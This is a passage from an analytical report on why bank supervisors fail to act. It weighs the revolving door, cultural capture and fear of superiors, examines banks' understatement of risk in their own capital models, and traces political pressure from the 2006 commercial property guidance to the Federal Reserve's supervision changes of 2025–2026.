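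There is better evidence that some officials do think about their next job. Federal employees who earn above a certain salary face restrictions on what they can do after leaving government. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, the economists Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao used federal payroll records and found that salaries bunch just below that threshold, as if some officials were giving up pay to avoid the restrictions. The study covers the whole federal government, and officials who want to be free to leave aren't necessarily lenient while they stay. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside jobs don't matter to regulators.

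Tarullo doubts that hopes of a job at a bank explain much in bank supervision. He argues that a bank hiring a supervisor would want the brightest and most rigorous person available, and that most political appointees who go into finance after government came from finance. Agarwal and colleagues, who compared state and federal examiners, also found no support for the idea that officials hoping for jobs at banks are lenient.

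The revolving door can weaken supervision even if nobody trades favours. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88% of the people in the sample who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with only 64% of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Lucca and colleagues warn that limits on moving to industry could make it even harder to recruit and keep able people. So a ban like Bair's might remove a few corrupt examiners but lose many good ones, though nobody has measured either number.

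### Seeing the bank as bankers do

The law professor James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence over regulators that doesn't depend on a bargain. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they identify with, people of higher status, or people they know. An examiner who spends every day with well-paid, knowledgeable bankers is exposed to all three influences and may sincerely come to believe that the bank's risks are under control.

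The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to review how it had supervised banks before the crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, most of them inside the New York Fed. It concluded that supervisors deferred too much to banks, so they searched less hard for problems and pursued them less forcefully. One interviewee said of the staff posted to the banks, "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in".

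But much of what employees told Beim was about the New York Fed itself. They said they avoided straying too far from what management thought and stopped raising points after superiors had rejected a few. Decisions moved slowly because so many people had to agree. Examiners in such an organisation would hesitate to challenge a bank even if they had no contact with bankers.

The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in October 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts in 2014.

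One recorded discussion was about a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised. Segarra's boss called it "legal but shady". After the team had questioned Goldman, a colleague of hers worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. The colleague may have been captured, but the worry was also practical, because examiners depend on a bank's staff for much of what they know, and a hostile bank can answer every question narrowly.

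Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her managers disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, seven months after she started. The New York Fed said it dismissed her entirely because of her performance, and it "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

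The recordings are valuable because they show what supervisors said to one another, which the reports on the 2023 failures almost entirely leave out. But they cover one team at one bank, and Segarra, who made them, was in a dispute with her employer. They also don't show whether her managers overruled her because they thought like Goldman, which would be cultural capture, because they expected trouble from their own bosses, or because they thought she was wrong. The other examiners in the room would have learned the same lesson about contradicting a manager in each case.

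A better test would compare examiners who have spent years at a bank with examiners who have just arrived there. If daily contact causes leniency, the newcomers should rate the bank more harshly. The interviews and recordings do not allow that comparison.

### Fear of being overruled

Tarullo thinks the most important incentives come from inside the agency. He was a governor of the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017 and led its supervision work, so he writes partly about people in his own former position. He separates an agency's appointed leaders from the career staff who examine banks, which earlier theories often did not. Kane's theory that officials put off closing a bank until they have left office fits a leader with a fixed term, but an examiner has no power to close a bank and may stay for decades.

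Examiners learn things about a bank that do not appear in standard data, which makes them useful but also makes their work hard for senior officials to check. An official in Washington can read the final report, but it will not mention a flaw in the bank's risk model that the examiner missed. Tarullo says examiners have occasionally ignored instructions they disagreed with and reported that they had carried them out.

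When senior officials hear of an examiner's mistake, it is usually that the examiner was too harsh. A bank that thinks so can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress, but nobody complains about an examiner who is too lenient. A flaw in a bank's risk model can also stay harmless until a market falls years later, whereas pollution from a badly regulated factory may reach the neighbours within days.

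Examiners also have a lot to lose if their superiors reject a recommendation. They may miss out on promotions, bonuses and good assignments, and their colleagues may take them less seriously. If the bank finds out, it may resist or ignore the examiner's next demand because it knows the agency will not back it up. Examiners therefore avoid topics they know the leadership dislikes, and sometimes topics on which it has said nothing. Staff can find their leaders' silence harder to deal with than hostility, because they spend so much time guessing what their leaders want.

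A supervisor who misses a serious problem also risks blame, since an inspector general will review any costly failure. Tarullo has asked many supervisors over the years why this risk doesn't make examiners stricter. They usually answered that a failure is unlikely and far off, while the consequences of crossing the leadership are immediate. He calls this evidence "decidedly unscientific", but the reasoning is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers.

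Suppose an examiner notices an unusual risk. If they keep quiet, there is a 2% chance that the risk will cause the bank to fail and that reviewers will blame them. If they speak up, they avoid that blame but face a 30% chance of a rebuff from a superior. Blame would hurt their career ten times as much as a rebuff, so if a rebuff counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.2 from keeping quiet and 0.3 from speaking up. They therefore keep quiet, even though a failure could cost the insurance fund billions. Speaking up would be safer for their career if superiors rejected fewer than one in five such warnings.

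The last part of the argument is that checklists can discourage examiners from pursuing hunches, even when leaders want strict supervision. Leaders cannot watch their staff, so they set priorities, such as how banks manage a fast-growing type of loan. Each new priority is added to the earlier ones, and the growing list leaves examiners less time for hunches. Examiners who cover everything on the list have done what leaders asked and have a defence if the bank later fails for some other reason, but they lose that defence if they skip an item to pursue a hunch.

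Checklists can also make supervision too fussy. Examiners may issue a matter requiring attention over a minor point to show superiors they are working on a priority, or insist that every bank follow the same "best practice". Supervisors can therefore make trivial demands of a bank and still miss the problem that is about to make it fail.

SVB fits this well. Its supervisors issued dozens of findings, but by Bowman's account these did not make the bank address its core financial risks. In 2021 they dropped a memorandum because they expected no support from policymakers, which is close to direct evidence that examiners avoided a rebuff. It is less clear that a checklist kept them from looking harder at interest rates. They may not have understood the danger, and Tarullo himself doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to find hidden risks.

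### Examiners moved after banks complained

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that superiors at the Federal Reserve had recently sidelined or removed some examiners after banks complained to Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision. Some examiners had taken her policies to mean that they should not be tough on banks. Six Democratic senators quoted the report in a letter of 18 February (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) and asked Bowman whether she had ever removed an examiner because of a bank's complaint and, if so, who had complained, about what, and how the complaint had reached her.

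The senators wanted answers within a week. When Banking Dive covered the letter, a Fed spokesperson confirmed only that the Fed had received it. The newspaper's report therefore relies on its sources, and it does not establish how many examiners moved or whether the complaints were fair. An agency should be able to replace an examiner who makes unreasonable demands, and a complaint may be the only way it learns of those demands.

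Tarullo's argument depends on how other examiners understood the original cases. If they believe they can lose their post over a complaint, they have a reason to avoid provoking one, whatever happened in those cases. The Fed has also made complaining easier. Reuters reported that it told banks to inform senior staff if they believe their examiners are not following its new, narrower standards (Price, 2026). Depositors and taxpayers who think an examiner is too lenient have no similar channel, and they would not know enough to use one.

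Another change makes leniency harder to detect. Price reports that the Fed has told staff to halt horizontal reviews at large banks unless its leaders consider them critically necessary. In these reviews, examiners investigate the same issue at several similar banks, which makes it easier to notice when one team has accepted something that others would not. Banks had long complained that the reviews were fishing expeditions.

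The Fed argues that its new approach corrects the checklist problem. According to a 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, SVB failed partly because supervisors had lost their focus on material financial risks, and "more findings do not equal better supervision". Tarullo would agree with that quoted sentence, but he calls the policy of looking only at material financial risks "badly misguided". According to Fortune (2025), Barr, who still sits on the Fed's board, said in November 2025 that growing pressure to weaken supervision would make it harder for examiners to act in time.

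Bowman also accepts, based on her SVB review, that fear inside the agency is a problem. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fed announced it would regroup its supervision into five regions and put one regional leader in charge. That could spare examiners the search for consensus that Beim's interviewees complained about in 2009. But it does not make examiners less likely to be rebuffed, and if they know who will decide, they may also know what that person does not want to hear.

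The reassignments test only part of Tarullo's theory. They show that complaints reach the leadership and suggest that examiners take notice. They provide no evidence about checklists, which he expects to cause trouble even under strict leaders. The reports also don't show that examiners changed any rating or dropped any finding as a result.

### Which explanation fits the record

Fear of superiors explains the pattern at failed banks better than hopes of a job at the bank or a shared outlook with bankers. Examiners at WaMu and SVB put their criticisms in writing year after year. Examiners who were courting a job at the bank, or who fully shared its outlook, would probably not have done so. The missing step was escalation, which usually needs the approval of someone more senior. Fear of superiors also helps explain why supervision of SVB was slow under leaders appointed by both parties.

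Cultural capture probably explains only why supervisors accepted a bank's own account of how serious a problem was, as they did with SVB's liquidity shortfall and WaMu's home loans. But a lack of expertise could have produced the same mistakes, and the FDIC also misjudged WaMu despite far less daily contact with the bank.

The evidence that supervisors failed to act because they feared their superiors comes mostly from what supervisors told Beim, Barr and Tarullo. Supervisors have a reason to give this account, since it is more comfortable to say that the boss would have refused than to admit that they trusted the bankers or hoped to work for them. The statistical studies deal almost entirely with the revolving door, because researchers can learn from public CVs who left for a bank, but not whose warnings a superior rejected.

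The agencies could settle much of this with records they already hold of which examiner worked on which bank, what the examiner recommended, what superiors approved, and who was later promoted or left for the industry. Matching those records would show whether examiners are more lenient with banks that later hire them, whether they become more lenient after years at the same bank, and whether those who push for enforcement action and are overruled are promoted less often than those who never push for it.

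## Reliance on banks' own risk models

In April 2022 SVB brought its measured interest rate risk back down by changing an assumption about its depositors. Its examiners could have rejected the new figure. For many capital requirements, however, regulators have agreed to let a bank use an internal model, its own method of measuring its risk, as the basis for how much capital it must hold. A lower risk estimate then saves the bank money, whether or not the risk has fallen.

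### Why regulators accepted banks' own figures

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed the first international capital rules in 1988. Basel I sorted assets into a few groups, each with a fixed risk weight between 0% and 100%. Almost every loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a solid manufacturer as to a struggling one. The struggling one paid more interest, so banks had a reason to shift lending toward the riskier borrowers in each group.

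Banks also knew far more about their borrowers than any supervisor did. They had years of accounts, repayment records and loan officers' impressions of the borrowers' managers, and the larger banks had built statistical models from this information. The committee's next agreement, Basel II, put some of it into the rules.

Supervisors set demanding conditions for approving a bank's risk model. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) describes the process in Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. A bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. Supervisors then examined the model, and the bank had to test it again every year. After approval, the bank could not move individual loans in or out of the model to reduce its capital requirement. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the sample applied for approval, but these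 were the largest and accounted for about half the loans.

Some economists objected at the time that a finely tuned rule is better than a crude one only if somebody can enforce it. Many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and a supervisor has to judge whether the bank built each one honestly as well as competently.

### From default probability to required capital

For a loan to a company, the calculation has four steps:

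1. The bank's model estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year.
2. A formula written by the regulators turns that probability into a risk weight. It also uses the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, the amount the borrower would owe by then, and the time left on the loan. In the simpler version of the system, regulators fix these other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank estimates them too.
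3. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight to get its risk-weighted assets.
4. The bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets.

At the old risk weight of 100%, a bank needs 8 of capital for a loan of 100. If the bank's model leads to a weight of 35%, the risk-weighted amount is 35 and the bank needs only 2.8 of capital. The same capital can then support almost three times as much lending.

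Under the formula, a small cut in the estimated probability of default lowers required capital much more for the safest borrowers than for risky ones.

### The same company at two banks

Banks might use their models for different kinds of borrower, so a comparison of model-based and fixed capital requirements would normally mix up the effect of the rules with differences between borrowers. Behn and colleagues could avoid this problem because German supervisors approved models in stages. For several years, a company could have one loan from a bank whose capital requirement already depended on the bank's own default estimate and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first could hold less capital by making a lower estimate.

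One study of loans from 2008 to 2012 found that default estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where capital requirements depended on them. For a typical borrower, that cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The estimates were also too low compared with actual defaults. Loans under approved models had an average estimated default probability of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. The gap lasted through the recovery, and the same banks' estimates were not too low for loans still under the fixed weights. The 2009 recession does not explain either fact, though it could explain a gap lasting a year or two, since the models were based on past data.

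The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups by estimated risk:

| Loans, by the bank's estimate | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per 100 lent, using the estimate | Capital per 100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | About 9 times as high | 1.9 | 6.1 |
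| Second quarter | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Riskiest quarter | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Across all four groups, capital based on actual defaults would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%. Banks with less capital also reported lower risk estimates for the same company than banks with more capital.

None of this proves that anyone cheated. The banks did not cut their estimates for existing customers after approval. The shortfall came mostly from new loans, and it could have an innocent explanation. If several banks compete for a customer, the one whose model is too optimistic will tend to offer the best terms and win, so its new loans will be riskier than its model predicts. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but doubt that it explains the whole shortfall, because banks charged higher interest on the loans under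 approved models. The banks seem to have priced in a risk that their reported estimates left out. This evidence is weaker than the rest, since the researchers had to reconstruct the interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

The supervisors who had approved these models did not notice the error because they checked one model at a time, and defaults among safe borrowers are rare. Suppose a model covers 200 loans from the safest quarter. The bank's estimate of 0.06% implies about one default every eight years, while the actual rate of 0.53% implies about one a year. A single default in the first year would look like bad luck. The error becomes obvious only when someone combines the results of many models.

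Germany's central bank could have done that, because the data came from its own loan register. The supervisors had much of the information that knowing inaction requires, but they did not see the interest rates and probably did not understand what the rest implied.

### Evidence from American loans

Large companies often take out syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the default estimates that different banks reported to US regulators for the same loan and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk.

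An earlier version of the paper, from 2014, covers 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Average estimates differed by as much as one percentage point between banks with low and high capital, which could change the risk-weighted amount of a typical loan by a third. The link between capital and estimates remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual level of optimism, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to bolder banks holding less capital and worrying less about their borrowers. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to challenge an estimate.

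Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements, so they had less reason to understate risk unless they were already preparing for approval. Behn and colleagues found the worst understatement among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found it among riskier ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the same formula. Because that explanation is used for opposite patterns, it is less convincing than one that predicted either pattern in advance.

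Banks can also disagree honestly about how risky a loan is. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found large differences between the default estimates of nine big US banks, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) found more disagreement about larger loans. A low estimate for one loan is therefore weak evidence about a bank's motives, but it is harder to explain as honest disagreement when a bank's estimates fall across many loans as its capital runs short.

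### Trading losses

Banks also use models to set capital for the securities and derivatives they trade. The usual measure is value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors can check the estimate quickly because they can compare it with each day's gain or loss. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate estimate about 0.63 times a quarter on average.

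*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted breaches at some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013, using 497 quarterly observations. Breaches averaged 0.54 per quarter, very close to the target, but the models overstated risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis. The average was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

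When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it also had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Greater risk alone should not explain this, because a riskier bank should also have a higher value at risk. The crisis may have reduced capital and made the models less accurate at the same time. Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter to remove shocks common to all of them, but some banks may still have had both worse models and worse losses.

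Begley and colleagues also used a threshold in the rules. Capital for trading risk is a multiple of value at risk. In the schedule they presented, the multiple is 3 for a bank with up to four breaches in the past year and rises in steps to 4 for ten or more. Banks just past the fourth breach had already attracted extra scrutiny and so had less to lose. They had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below the threshold. Model quality is unlikely to change so sharply at that point.

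The penalty for understating risk is weak. Suppose a bank's honest estimate of its value at risk is $100 million, which requires three times that, or $300 million, in capital. If it reports $60 million instead, it needs only $180 million. Even at the maximum multiple of four, it needs $240 million, still less than if it had reported honestly. Supervisors would by then be pressing it to fix the model, but it would already have got by with less capital when capital was hardest to raise.

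### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that relied heavily on market borrowing instead of deposits. Its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), approved its risk models on 29 June 2007. In its half-year results, quoted in the blog post *Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007), the bank attributed a 30% rise in its interim dividend to the benefits of Basel II. According to The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* (2007), the bank also planned to buy back shares and warned that rising interest rates would slow its profit growth. Customers were queuing to withdraw their savings seven weeks after the results.

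The models may have been reasonable. They measured the risk that borrowers would not repay their mortgages, but Northern Rock failed because it could no longer borrow. More capital might have reassured its lenders, though it would not have replaced the funding it had lost. The FSA's mistake was to let the bank plan to pay out more of its capital because the risk of mortgage defaults looked low, even though its funding was so fragile.

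The FSA had little analysis of its own to check the bank's account against. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel put Northern Rock under the lightest regime in early 2006 and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that the FSA's internal auditors later reviewed its supervision of the bank and found many basic errors. The FSA had not required its supervisors to produce developed financial analysis. *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* (Mayes) suggests that the work of adopting Basel II may have distracted from the fundamentals.

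The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, told Parliament it was "nearly impossible" to predict the consequences of the credit crunch, according to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*. That is a fair defence for not foreseeing the date or scale of the crisis, but a weaker one for not acting on Northern Rock's dependence on market funding, which was visible before the crunch. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* called that dependence reckless and concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* records that, after the audit, the FSA promised better supervision but kept its principles-based approach and repeated that boards had the main responsibility for their firms.

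### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, made the trades. One London trader, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in a 2013 report. In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit for several days in a row. At the end of the month JPMorgan switched the office to a new model, which cut its measured risk by about half and put it back under the limit, even though the traders kept adding to their positions. The office also broke other risk limits repeatedly over the next few months. JPMorgan abandoned the new model in May.

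The OCC, which supervised JPMorgan's main bank, had received notice of both the breaches and the new model but did not challenge the change at the time. It could have done so without a better model of credit derivatives, because the old model had produced a figure twice as high for much the same positions only days before. The OCC could have asked the bank to explain the difference and to keep reporting both figures until it did.

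JPMorgan could easily absorb the loss, so it was not close to failing. The OCC also had to monitor many other activities at a huge bank, and it is not clear that the officials who received the reports understood them.

### When relying on a bank's expertise is justified

Supervisors cannot rebuild every model at every bank, and their versions would often be worse than the bank's. Relying on a bank's knowledge is reasonable as long as the supervisor also has an estimate, produced outside the bank's control, that could show the bank is wrong. Without one, even expert supervisors have no grounds to disagree and end up deferring to the bank.

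Such an estimate can be quite rough. For a German loan, it could have been another bank's figure for the same company, and for JPMorgan, it was the old model's result. Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk less for the few companies rated by an outside agency. They suggest that banks may have feared comparison with the rating, but the finding is tentative because so few companies had one.

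The leverage ratio is the simplest check. It compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores risk weights, so a bank cannot improve it by changing a default estimate. After the financial crisis, the Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* supported using a leverage ratio alongside the risk-based rules. The international minimum of 3% requires 3 of capital on the loan of 100, barely more than the 2.8 from the model, so it catches only extreme cases. Ignoring risk also means that a bank close to the limit needs the same capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, which gives it a reason to choose the loan.

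An output floor limits how far banks' models can reduce capital requirements below the level set by regulators' standard weights. Borchgrevink's *The Basel I floor* describes an earlier version that used the Basel I rules as a backstop. In 2017 the Basel Committee set the current floor at 72.5%. On the loan of 100, this raises the requirement from 2.8 to 5.8 (72.5% of the standard 8). The new requirement is close to the 6.1 that actual defaults implied for the safest quarter of German loans.

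The floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, not to each loan, so high requirements on risky loans can offset low ones on supposedly safe loans. Where the floor binds, the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further or by finding borrowers who really are safer, even though models were introduced to reward the latter. The standard weights are an independent benchmark, but a crude one that doesn't account for the particular borrower.

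Stress tests run by supervisors come closest to an independent estimate of risk. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Banks supply the data on their loans, and the results affect how much capital they must hold.

A stress test can still model the wrong danger. Ireland's tests gave reassuring results before its banks collapsed, and McCarthy admitted that the FSA's had been incomplete. SVB was not due for a Federal Reserve test until 2024, and an earlier one might not have helped, because the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

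In December 2024 banks sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy of its stress tests. Their complaint is reasonable, since a secret model can contain errors that nobody outside the agency can find, and those errors can force a bank to hold billions more in capital. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the models for comment, so banks and outside researchers can now check them. It also proposed to consult the public on its scenarios before using them.

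But a bank that has the supervisor's models and scenario can calculate its result in advance and move into assets whose losses the models underestimate. Banks did much the same when they wrote credit lines lasting just under a year. For this reason, Behn and colleagues doubt that replacing banks' models with supervisors' models would solve the problem. The supervisor still gets its own figure from a published model, but that figure becomes less informative as banks arrange their portfolios around the model. The Federal Reserve could limit this effect by varying its scenarios and revising its models often, but that would make requirements less predictable, which banks dislike.

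Comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower is a relatively easy check, and US regulators already collect the figures for large syndicated loans. Plosser and Santos warn that the check can weaken once banks know about it, because they may report what they expect other lenders to report instead of what they believe. They also point out that there was no specified penalty for a model that performed badly.

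## Political pressure and the burden of proof

An examiner who doubts a bank's estimate of its own risk has to convince the agency that the doubt justifies action. Agencies rarely write down how much evidence that takes, and the amount changes with the economy and politics.

### Why officials demand more evidence in good times

The argument that political pressure makes supervisors too slow has five steps:

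1. Restraining a bank has a cost now, and people can see it.
2. The harm it prevents is uncertain and may be years away.
3. The people who bear the cost know who caused it, and they complain.
4. The people it protects don't know that anyone protected them, so they don't defend the supervisor.
5. In good times officials therefore hear mostly from one side, and they want more evidence before they act.

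Groups other than banks also complain. When US agencies proposed higher capital requirements for home loans with small down payments, many community groups objected because they expected poorer applicants to get fewer mortgages. In disputes over workplace safety, employees oppose employers, but strict bank supervision has very few supporters in normal times. Tarullo counts only a handful of legislators, a couple of very small public interest groups and some academics. Insured depositors have little reason to push for strict supervision because their money is guaranteed, and a bank's existing borrowers already have their loans.

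To illustrate the fifth step, suppose that restraining a sound bank does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous one alone does 9. Restraint is worthwhile whenever the chance that the bank is dangerous is above 10%. But officials who constantly hear about the harm from restraint, and never about the danger, may start to give the danger too little weight.

| Weight officials give to missing a dangerous bank | Chance of danger they require before acting |
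|---|---|
| 9 (the true cost) | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |

Tarullo cites a recent study of confidential supervisory records that found that examiners become stricter after periods of stress and more permissive during expansions. Political pressure would produce that pattern, but so would examiners who share the general optimism, as Ireland's did. After the 2008 crisis, Timothy Long, the OCC's chief examiner, said that in a boom, to "tell people to stop lending is hard to do".

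Even if the public wants lax supervision because most people care more about getting a loan than about a distant banking crisis, Tarullo argues that they change their minds once the crisis arrives. He compares supervision to monetary policy, where people like low interest rates until they cause inflation.

### The 2006 guidance on commercial property

Tarullo's main example is an attempt to restrain commercial property lending shortly before the 2008 crisis. *Regulatory Guidance on Concentrations in Commercial Real Estate Lending*, by the bank lawyers Pannell and Carothers, describes how the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OTS proposed joint guidance in January 2006 for banks that were lending heavily on offices, shops, apartment blocks and building land. Many officials remembered the property crash of the late 1980s. By 1993, commercial property loans made up almost 30% of assets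 at banks that went on to fail, compared with 11% at other banks.

The proposal set thresholds of 100% of a bank's capital for construction and land loans and 300% for wider commercial property lending. A bank that reached either threshold would have to manage the risk more carefully, with limits approved by its board and a plan for a downturn, and consider whether it needed more capital. If it could not meet its capital needs, supervisors might require a plan to raise capital or cut back the loans.

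The agencies received more than 5,700 comment letters, when the country had about 9,000 banks and thrifts. Most came from banks and their trade associations, and the vast majority opposed the plan. By early industry estimates, nearly a third of all banks would cross at least one threshold.

State supervisors objected too. Their association argued that the property market was healthy, that recent examinations had found most banks managing these loans prudently, and that supervisors already had the tools to deal with the rest. It also worried that small banks would move from a business they understood into unfamiliar ones. This concern was reasonable, because larger companies had already taken much of the market for car loans, credit cards and home mortgages.

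At a congressional hearing in September, recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *A Review of Regulatory Proposals on Basel Capital and Commercial Real Estate* (2006), Bernie Sanders warned against giving big banks an unfair advantage. He also shared the estate agents' concern that regulators underestimated "the strength and stability of the commercial real estate market". Barney Frank, the committee's senior Democrat, said it would be disingenuous for regulators to claim that mere guidance had no real effect. According to American Banker's *Legislators Press Agencies on Basel, CRE Guidelines*, members of both parties were uniformly critical and suggested that the plan could cause a credit crunch. John Reich, the OTS director, broke with the other regulators and said the guidance could hurt community banks if it remained unchanged.

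The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC issued the final version in December 2006 as *Concentrations in Commercial Real Estate Lending, Sound Risk Management Practices*. OBA's summary for bankers, *Joint Guidance on Commercial Real Estate Concentrations*, emphasised that the guidance set no absolute limit on property lending. Examiners would instead check whether a bank above the thresholds had adequate capital and risk management.

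More than 500 banks failed over the next few years, and Tarullo notes that many of them had lost heavily on commercial property. Friend, Glenos and Nichols (2013), in *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance*, found that banks above the thresholds failed more often than banks below them, so the agencies had been worried about the right banks. MortgageOrb's *White Paper Links Bank Failures With Commercial Real Estate Lending* reports that 13% of the banks that exceeded only the construction threshold failed.

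That figure also shows why the decision was hard. If supervisors had forced every bank in that group to cut its lending, they would have restrained almost seven banks that survived for each one that failed. With the hypothetical costs above, a 13% chance of failure is just enough to justify restraining a bank. An official who gave the danger a third less weight than it deserved would not have intervened.

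The episode is good evidence that the complaints came from one side, but weaker evidence that they changed what supervisors did, because the agencies still issued the guidance 11 months after proposing it. The agencies had also started late, as the number of FDIC-supervised banks above the 300% threshold had been rising significantly since 2000, long before the hearing. The hearing may have made examiners more reluctant to use the guidance, but the published record does not show whether it did.

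### Changing strictness without changing a rule

The agencies had to publish the 2006 guidance and collect comments on it, which gave opponents something specific to attack. An agency's leaders can make supervision stricter or looser with much less publicity. They can tell examiners to leave certain subjects alone, or require more proof before anyone sends a bank a notice or proposes an enforcement action. The published capital rules stay the same, but banks can take more risk before anyone stops them. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation".

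The pressure SVB's supervisors felt to produce more proof did not require a formal policy either. Leaders can also use the same methods to make supervision stricter than the rules require, as banks have long complained. But a bank can object to an unreasonable demand, while the public does not know when an examiner drops a reasonable one.

A higher burden of proof delays action more when a danger produces little evidence before it causes losses. Bad loans produce evidence as borrowers miss payments, but a bet on interest rates may produce almost none until rates move, and by then the loss has happened. An examiner who wanted SVB to sell bonds in late 2021, while the loss was still bearable, would have had to justify the sale by pointing to a possible rise in rates.

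The wording of a legal test can have the same effect. The new OCC and FDIC rule requires future harm to be "likely" before an unsafe practice can justify a cease-and-desist order. If "likely" means more probable than not, a practice with a one-in-five chance of destroying a bank would not meet the test, even though stopping it might be well justified. Examiners could still issue a matter requiring attention, which has a lower threshold.

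### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The OCC and the FDIC proposed that rule in October 2025 and took public comments, so it is not stealth deregulation. It was meant to concentrate supervision on practices that could materially damage a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve has pursued the same aim mostly through instructions to its own staff. It adopted supervisory operating principles in October 2025 and updated them in a memorandum dated 21 April 2026, which includes the limits on horizontal reviews.

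The Federal Reserve published the memorandum, so these instructions are not secret either. Starling Insights, a publication that shares its name with the firm Bowman hired to review SVB's supervision, reports that the Federal Reserve has also begun publishing supervisory manuals it traditionally kept confidential. Bowman argues that banks should be able to see what supervisors expect of them, just as they can see the rules.

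Outsiders still can't see how examiners apply the principles. Tarullo gives the example of the internal models that banks use to set capital for their trading. Examiners could treat checking such a model as a review of process, which they should now emphasize less, or as a review of financial risk, which they should emphasize more. Outsiders may learn which they chose only when a market falls and a bank loses more than its model predicted.

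The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings for large banks in November 2025. A large bank can now count as "well managed" even if examiners rate its governance and controls as deficient, as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. SVB had roughly that combination of ratings after its August 2022 downgrade.

Supervisors will also have fewer people to gather evidence. Tarullo cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Federal Reserve plans to cut its bank supervision staff by 30%. Staffing had already fallen behind the growth of the banks. The Federal Reserve System had about 50% more supervisory staff in 2022 than in 2001, while the assets of the five largest bank holding companies more than tripled, adjusted for inflation, between 1999 and 2024. Supervisors with less time to investigate will find it harder to meet a higher burden of proof.

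Bowman described further changes in testimony that the Federal Reserve published on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes, she said the reorganisation of supervision would match leaders' authority to their responsibilities and reduce delays in responding to safety concerns. She also reported that banks with up to $6 billion of assets can now qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12. Congress had required the increase from the previous limit of $3 billion.

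The stress tests have changed too. The Federal Reserve will set each large bank's extra capital requirement from the average of its two latest annual results. If a bank's result rises from 3% to 5%, for example, the average rises only to 4% in the first year. Averaging makes requirements more predictable for banks, but the requirements take two years to fully reflect a newly discovered danger.

### Process as a distraction or a warning

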